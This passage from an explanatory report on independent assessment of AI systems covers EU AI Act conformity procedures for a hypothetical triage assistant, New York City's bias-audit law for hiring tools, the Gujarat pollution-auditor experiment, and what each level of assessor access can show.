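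Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they have applied harmonised standards. The amending text in the Official Journal of the European Union preserves that option for products containing AI, and states that adding a high-risk system does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. To use it, however, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a standard on risk management alone would not be enough.

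### The triage assistant's route

If the assistant is not a medical device, the company can use internal control, and the first outsider to examine the file might be a regulator investigating a death. If it is, the company will almost certainly need a notified body.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. An assistant that uses a patient's symptoms to assess how urgently they need care very probably qualifies. The regulation's Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. If a wrong decision could cause death, the rule points to class III, the highest.

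Under the Digital Omnibus, if a product falls under both the medical device law and Annex III, as this one would, the company follows the medical device procedure, and the AI Act's requirements become part of the same assessment. The notified body also has to assess the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which the company can build into the one it already maintains for medical devices. Notified bodies that already work under the medical device law can assess the AI requirements for now, if someone has checked their independence and competence on certain points. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

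The amendment is clearer about the procedure than about the date. The assistant would have to comply from 2 December 2027 as a triage system in Annex III, but from 2 August 2028 as a medical device that needs an outside check. The regulation gives no express rule for a system in both groups, so the company would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

These rules give the company a reason to describe its product modestly. If it calls the assistant a tool for managing queues, it might avoid the medical device law and, with it, assessment by a notified body. But the intended purpose depends on everything the company tells customers, including its sales material. If the company describes the product as "administrative support" in the instructions but promises in a brochure that it will catch heart attacks, the assessor should raise the contradiction before examining any test results.

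After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, accepting responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Providers of most systems in Annex III must also register them in an EU database before sale. If a notified body took part in the assessment, the hospital can find its identification number beside the CE mark. A mark with no number generally means that the provider assessed itself.

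### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Companies rarely want to work out for themselves what "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative" means. EU product law has long dealt with this by leaving the technical detail of its general legal requirements to harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission requests a standard from a recognised standards organisation, whose committees draft it. The Commission then reviews the draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

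Publication of the reference creates a presumption of conformity. If a company follows the standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that takes another approach has to demonstrate compliance without this presumption, which usually costs more and is riskier.

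The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". This limit matters especially now because the first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations writing the AI standards, describes it as setting requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. It is not specific to any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which publishes its reference, appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October.

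If the triage company follows EN 18286, it gains a presumption that its quality management meets Article 17, but not that the assistant is accurate. Article 15 needs its own standards, and these were further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in July 2026. Until the Commission publishes a reference for a standard on accuracy and robustness, a provider has to justify its own approach to both.

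Such a standard may not relieve the company of much of this work. A standard covering every sector could help by explaining how to choose a metric, report uncertainty and document a threshold, but it could hardly set a limit on how many heart attacks a triage assistant may miss. A later standard for medical AI might do so, and the Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the law governing their product together. For now, the company's 2 percent limit depends on its own reasons and on whoever checks them.

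### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards can determine in practice what a law requires, so it matters who drafts them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committees' minutes made public. The group had earlier asked the Commission for the affiliations and minutes, but the Commission answered that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

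The group argued that citizens should be able to see who is writing the harmonised standards, partly because the EU's Court of Justice had treated such standards as part of EU law in a 2016 ruling, *James Elliott Construction*. The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus, and that it exercises control by requesting the standards, monitoring the work and reviewing the results. Seven of its officials observed the AI committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission said it could not interfere with technical content if the drafting followed the rules and the result matched the law.

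The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more transparent procedures and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

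Experts from AI companies know which tests are feasible, and a committee without them might write a standard that nobody could follow. But these experts also have an interest in a standard that their employers' products already meet. In its review, the Commission can catch a draft that contradicts the Act, but where the Act only requires something "appropriate", a lenient draft and a strict one might both be consistent with it. Assessors could better judge a standard they rely on if the drafters' employers were public.

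### How an auditor examines a management system

Quality management is the part of the Act with a usable standard, and auditors have the most experience with it because they have examined management systems in manufacturing for decades. The auditor first checks that the company has a written procedure for each thing the standard requires, such as approving a new version of the assistant or investigating a complaint. The auditor then visits, in person or remotely, to find out whether staff follow those procedures.

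The auditor does this largely by interviewing people and sampling records. Suppose the triage company's procedure requires a physician to review every report of a missed emergency within five working days. The auditor asks an employee who handles the reports to explain, without looking at the manual, what happens when one arrives. The auditor, not the company, then picks 12 of last year's 140 reports and follows each one from the hospital's message to the physician's decision and any change in the software.

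A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. One review that took seven days would probably be a minor nonconformity. Stopping reviews of reports altogether would be a major one, because the system could no longer serve its purpose. The company has to correct the problem and find its cause, and certifiers normally withhold a certificate until the company has dealt with any major nonconformities.

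A random sample can miss problems even when everyone is honest. If the company mishandled 14 of the 140 reports, or 10 percent, a random sample of 12 would contain none of the mishandled ones about 27 percent of the time. Conducting interviews and checking the hospitals' own complaint logs would make auditors more likely to detect the problem, which is one reason they combine sources of evidence.

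The voluntary counterpart is certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities and keep improving its practice. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any out. Independent certifiers usually audit in two stages, first checking the documents and then how they are used in practice. They return for surveillance audits about once a year and fully recertify the organisation every three years.

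The skills and much of the paperwork for ISO/IEC 42001 carry over to EN 18286. But ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation a lot of freedom to set its own objectives for AI, while the objective under Article 17 is compliance with the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done some of the work for Article 17, though the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. A buyer should also check the certificate's scope, because it can cover just one office or line of business and may not include the team that built the triage assistant.

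A management audit gives mostly indirect evidence about the product, but it can also produce direct evidence. If nine of the 12 sampled reports describe chest pain that the assistant rated as non-urgent, the auditor has found a probable fault in the product while checking the complaint procedure. A good auditor would pursue the fault, and the hospital should ask whether the auditor's instructions allow this.

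### The PIP breast implants

Auditors can also inspect a quality system for years while the product differs from the one described in its file. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer. PIP was approved to use a medical-grade silicone gel but filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system.

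TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010. PIP's founder, who later went to prison for fraud, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from inspectors.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its auditors would have discovered the fraud by looking at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. The court ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15) in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not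 comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

The court also held that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect patients, but it left damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in a case brought by other women, a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The ruling showed that under the old rules, a duty that began only when the auditor saw warning signs gave little protection if the company decided what the auditor saw. EU lawmakers responded in the Medical Device Regulation, adopted later in 2017. It requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years, and to test a sample of the products during the visit. These rules would apply to the triage assistant if it is a medical device in one of the higher-risk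 classes. The AI Act's own procedure in Annex VII is weaker. It provides for periodic audits at which the notified body may carry out extra tests, but it does not require unannounced visits or tests at every audit. The Act's internal control procedure involves no auditor visits.

Most AI companies are not committing deliberate fraud as PIP did, but their products can still innocently stop matching their files. The triage company might document and test one version of the assistant, then switch to a cheaper language model, or the supplier might update the model without changing its name. An auditor would see the same procedures, but patients would be using a different product. The remedy is similar to the one for implants. The assessor records the exact version and settings running at a hospital, compares them with the file, and reruns part of the documented test on that installation. Whether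 a change is large enough to require a new conformity assessment is a separate question, which the Act handles through the concept of substantial modification.

### What process evidence adds to testing

PIP showed the need for product tests, but checking a company's procedures also matters, because a test covers only the cases someone put into it. An aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, is rare and often fatal, and a set of 400 true emergencies might not include one. The assistant could then pass with a miss rate below 2 percent without being able to recognise the condition. An auditor can check whether the company has a procedure for preventing such gaps, for example by listing rare and deadly conditions and having physicians write test cases for each.

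The hospital also wants to know what will happen next year if medical guidelines change, the supplier retires the current model, or a new virus brings in patients with symptoms nobody has seen before. Tests cannot sample these events before they happen, but records can show how the company handled the last such change, how long it took to notice a problem, and whether anyone had the authority to withdraw the product. This process evidence is often the only evidence available before such failures cause harm.

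This is a good reason for the Act to require quality management, and for a hospital to ask about it. The strength of the evidence depends on how directly it concerns the product. It is weak evidence that the company has a procedure for reviewing missed emergencies. It would be much stronger evidence if an auditor traced 12 missed emergencies chosen at random and confirmed that, in each case, the company found the cause and added a test that the installed version now passes, because those test results describe the software that patients use. The hospital would still need to know how often the software misses emergencies.

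## Checking a fixed metric: bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

The EU AI Act lets the triage company choose its own measure of accuracy and its own limit, whereas New York City's rules for hiring software state exactly what an auditor must calculate. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The calculation leaves little room for argument, but much still depends on which tools the law covers, which data the auditor uses and what anyone does with the result.

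### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). To be covered, a tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone, so software that only transcribes interviews doesn't count. A computer must also have worked out at least some of the factors or their weights, which excludes a points formula that a manager wrote by hand.

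Coverage also depends on whether the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Suppose two shops rent the same CV-screening tool. One interviews everyone who scores above 70, while the other gives the score and a manager's rating equal weight. Only the first shop needs an audit, although the tool scores applicants identically in both, so the rule itself can set the scope too narrowly. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and Wright and colleagues point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

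### Who audits, and what the employer publishes

An employer may not use a covered tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rule doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or any particular qualification.

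Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and ratio. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The notice has to explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

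Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't define a violation as one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the cost of breaking the law is hard to predict.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward after the tool has screened them. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. An auditor of an invented retailer with 812 applicants might produce this table:

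| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 300 | 129 | 43% | 0.86 |
| Native American | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.67 |

For Black applicants, the auditor divides 129 by 300 to get 43 percent, then divides 43 by 50 to get 0.86. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations such as Black women, because a tool can treat women and Black applicants well on average but not Black women.

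The ratio for the 12 Native American applicants is too unstable to mean much. It would be 0.83 if the tool had picked one more of them and 0.50 if it had picked one fewer. A small group can also distort the other groups' ratios. If the tool had picked nine of the 12, Native American applicants would have had the highest selection rate, and the ratios would have fallen to 0.67 for White applicants and 0.57 for Black applicants, even if the tool had picked the same number of each as before.

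The city lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they explain why and still report the group's size and rate. The 12 applicants are 1.5 percent, so this auditor could omit their ratio. But a minimum number of people would have been a better test than a percentage of whether a group is too small. In one of the city's worked examples, a group of four men makes up 2.4 percent of 168 applicants, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for them. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a fairly precise one.

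For tools that only score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample. This can hide differences among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group score above the median, and men have the ten highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top ten will interview no women.

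### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's example with 168 applicants, the tool scores people for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result and gave proper notice would comply with the law and could keep using the tool, unless another law prevented it. An employer that had no audit would violate the law even if its tool selected every group equally. Compliance therefore shows that someone did the calculation and the employer published the result, whatever it was.

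Many readers will look for 0.8 anyway, because of the four-fifths rule in US employment practice. The city's formula follows the federal guidelines that contain this rule, but the city left out the threshold. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation, in which the employer may be able to justify the difference by showing that its criteria are job-related. An employer can still lose a lawsuit when the ratio is above 0.8.

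Federal support for this approach is also less certain than it was. The four-fifths rule is used to detect disparate impact, where a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcement against disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. An employer that treats 0.8 as a pass mark relies on a convention that the city never adopted and that federal agencies may stop using.

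### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations don't check whether the people the tool selects do the job well. A tool could pick the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women. Its ratio would be 1.00, but it would pass over many of the strongest women and make the women it selected look less able than the men. A low ratio is also hard to interpret without evidence about job performance, since that evidence might justify the difference or show that the tool is rejecting good applicants.

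The data may also come mostly from other employers. Under the city's rule, an employer can rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a large employer, but 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small one, a ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, the rates are 51 and 48 percent, so the small employer can publish a ratio of 0.94. Pooling different jobs can hide a problem in the same way. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

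Even an employer that uses only its own records has some choice over which ones to include. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets employers exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the exclusion. An auditor should ask why a period is missing, because dropping one bad quarter could raise a ratio without any change to the tool.

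The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Wright and colleagues mention that the first US case of algorithmic hiring bias, which federal regulators settled in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that software would not have examined age. The ratios also leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. In one of the city's examples, there are 250 such applicants, about 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. The employer has to publish their number, but not how many of them it selected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness among the difficulties they met while building software for these audits.

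### How many employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, much as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues, who ran the study, checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. They counted 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5 percent) had published an audit.

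The other 95 percent weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or might be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and the sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The study is good evidence that a job seeker would rarely find an audit, but it can't show how many employers broke the law.

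The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then not published it. These are impressions rather than measurements, but selective publication is a plausible explanation for the good published results. An employer that publishes a poor ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a federal lawsuit, which could cost it far more than the city's fines. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

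Auditors used the 2 percent rule to leave out 20 percent of the ratios the reports could have contained, and most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous people.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right department. The blog post puts the number of test calls at 12, so the percentage is rough, but the problem was plainly common. Even with a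 working hotline, a low number of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that a tool was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. The 32 companies were on the department's list because researchers already knew that they had published audits. The comparison therefore covers only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that published nothing.

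The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point carries little weight because the department had barely looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and make more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to pursue all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so.

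The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. These resources could let the department look for violations itself, which it had declined to do before Levine arrived. The alert advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

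The audit duty itself has changed little. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees, and doesn't change what private employers must calculate or publish. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 is partly based on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits.

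### The case for a fixed metric

Anyone with the published counts can recalculate an impact ratio, and two honest auditors with the same data should get the same answer. Assessors could easily disagree, by contrast, about whether a triage assistant's miss rate is "appropriate" under the EU AI Act. The calculation should also be inexpensive, because the auditor needs a table of applicants and outcomes, not the tool's code or training data. A small employer could afford it more easily than a full study of how the tool works.

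Publication also lets outsiders check the auditors. Because the employers had posted their results, the Comptroller's staff could find potential violations that the city had missed. Under the EU Act's internal control route, by contrast, the provider normally keeps the technical file unless an authority asks for it.

Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do the most good inside companies, by making employers measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool. One employer told them it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. That would reduce algorithmic bias in the city, but not necessarily discrimination, since human recruiters may be worse. The law requires no equivalent figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a person would have treated her group better.

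Most of the law's weaknesses are in the rules around the metric, and the city could change those rules. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to file audits in a common format in one public repository. They also suggest a minimum ratio, but acknowledge that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give the audit a criterion, but it would also give employers another reason to choose favourable data, so it would work only if the rules on data became stricter too.

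A similar law could help the hospital choose a triage assistant by requiring every seller to publish how many true emergencies its test included and how many of them its product rated as less urgent. The hospital could then compare products and apply its own 2 percent limit. But the law would have to specify which patients go into the test and how physicians identify a true emergency, or a seller could improve its figure by leaving out difficult cases.

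## Choosing the assessor and the access it gets

A seller that can improve its figures by leaving out difficult cases can also look for an auditor who won't ask about them. In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, then decides whether to hire it again the next year. An auditor may lose a client by reporting a failure and may attract new ones by being known as lenient. Some of the clearest evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in India.

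### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state, has required outside pollution audits since 1996. A plant with high pollution potential hires a certified audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler fumes, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

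In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different terms for auditors would produce more honest reports. Before the study began, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that existing reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

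The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. Of these, 240 kept the old system. The other 233, chosen at random, had a new one for two years from 2009:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
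- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A 20 percent chance of a recheck at each plant is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have only about an 11 percent chance of never being rechecked.

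Under the old system, 29 percent of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the recheck put it above. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than a very low reading. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully at plants that hadn't chosen it.

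Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. They argue that each change depended on the others to be effective. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win clients. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the sampling would have a reason to skip it.

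### What carries over to AI audits

The experiment suggests that formal safeguards are not enough to ensure honest audits. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, were subject to rotation and could lose their certification, yet many still filed false reports. An auditor of AI systems with a certificate and a code of ethics may face the same pressure to report falsely if the company under audit can replace it.

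Buyers could copy much of the remedy. Suppose 20 hospitals interested in triage assistants pay into a common fund, and their association draws the assessor by lot from a list of qualified firms. A second panel of physicians then relabels 80 of the 400 emergencies in the test without seeing the first panel's labels. The triage company has no say in who assesses it, and the assessor gains nothing by pleasing the company. The hospitals may also want the product to pass, for example if one of them has already announced the purchase, so the association should hold the draw before anyone signs a contract.

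Software is in one way easier to recheck than factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so an auditor and a rechecker may get different readings even if both are honest. An assessor with a saved copy of the assistant can put the same cases to it again, and any differences will come only from random variation in its answers. But the company and its model supplier control that copy, and they could change the product without the assessor knowing.

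Other parts of the remedy transfer less well to AI audits. Random assignment works only if auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models. A flat fee requires a predictable amount of work. Pollution audits followed a fixed format, but there is none for auditing triage assistants. Accurate reports led to cleaner factories because the regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. An accurate bias audit in New York City has less effect because the law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

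Some assessors refuse payment, which removes the direct incentive to please a client. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, took no money from the AI company Anthropic for an assessment in autumn 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it still depends on AI companies for access. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on several companies' internal models, each company had to approve the release of its non-public information. Even without a fee, an assessor that expects to need access from the same company next year has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

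Brundage and colleagues propose more conventional protections: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing how auditors are paid should come first, because auditors there already had most of the conventional protections.

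### Competence and accreditation

An independent assessor can still be incompetent. To assess the triage assistant, a team needs emergency physicians to label cases, a statistician to plan the sample, engineers who understand language models, and someone trained to trace a decision through a company's records. Few firms employ all these people, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

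A buyer who can't judge a certifier's competence can check its accreditation. Each EU country has one national accreditation body, the UK has the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and the United States has several such bodies. These bodies assess certifiers against international standards and review one another's work. Unaccredited firms can also sell certificates, so the buyer should look up the certifier in the accreditation body's register and confirm that its accreditation covers AI.

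ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers that bars a firm from certifying a management system within two years of helping to set it up. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the audit team must understand AI, its risks and its effects on people, and that the certifier must allow enough time for the complexity of the client's AI work.

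A certifier that meets this standard is competent to audit the triage company's management but may not know how to test whether the assistant recognises a heart attack. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which has no requirements specific to AI. Official approval also doesn't guarantee good work, as the notified body in the breast implant case showed.

In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government considers a professional certification or registration scheme for individual assessors the most promising first step. It also plans a consortium to develop a code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need. Starting with individuals seems sensible, because an accreditation body needs a standard to judge firms against, and no detailed standard exists yet for testing most AI products.

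Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, outside evaluators of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must have expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential information. A company may go without an outside evaluator if it searches early and can't find a qualified one. The exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

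A skilled and independent assessor may still examine the wrong thing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an article from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The hospital might therefore ask a prospective assessor how it would look for harm that starts with a busy nurse rather than the software, whether it would talk to patients, and who can stop it from publishing an unfavorable result.

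### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on advanced AI with some of the largest AI companies. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it asks developers to watch for risks, put controls on them and have outsiders check that the controls work. Internal teams are supposed to deal with the risks they find, and an independent board committee oversees the findings and the response.

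Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that helped design the controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who qualifies would probably bring it business.

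But the gap she describes is visible in how companies have responded. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge only as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators, then sets out Anthropic's own conditions, including that evaluators should be experts and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These are good conditions, but because the accord has no definition, another company could choose weaker ones.

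### What each step of access can support

The assessor can judge only what the company lets it see. Access usually grows in steps, and each step lets the assessor support claims it couldn't before.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company has a procedure for reviewing missed emergencies | Staff follow the procedure |
| Queries | The version tested missed 6 of 400 emergencies | The hospital is running that version |
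| Logs and test data | The company's trial counted every emergency, including those the assistant failed to rate | Patients rated non-urgent came to no harm after they went home |
| Model internals | The model uses a patient's ethnicity in its ratings, even though its explanations don't mention it | Nurses will notice when a rating is wrong |
| Staff and live operation | Nurses corrected most of the wrong ratings on the shifts the assessor observed | They will do so on every shift |

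Documents are easy for the company to provide and show what it intended, but they are weak evidence of what happened, especially if the company selects them. An assessor can strengthen this evidence by asking questions. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal material and written answers, interviewed key employees, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this non-public evidence.

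With query access, which specialists call black-box access, the assessor sends its own cases to the assistant and reads the answers. This is the cheapest way to measure performance directly. The assessor doesn't have to rely on the company's choice of cases, but it must trust that the version it tests is the one on sale. It also can't tell from an answer why the assistant gave it, so it may not be able to predict which other patients would get a wrong one.

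Logs and raw test data let the assessor redo the company's calculation. Suppose the company reports 6 missed emergencies in 400, or 1.5 percent, but the logs include another 30 emergency patients whom the assistant failed to rate. If those count as misses under the agreed claim, the true rate is 36 in 430, or 8.4 percent. The assessor couldn't have found this by reading the company's report or by sending new cases. But the logs end when the patient leaves, so the assessor would need hospital records to learn what happened to the patient afterward.

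An assessor with access to model internals can examine the numbers inside the model that produce its answers, or change them to see what happens. Companies sometimes share the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Both can help find faults that ordinary test cases don't trigger. The triage company probably can't provide either, because it rents its language model from a supplier. Unless the model is open, the assessor would also need the supplier's permission.

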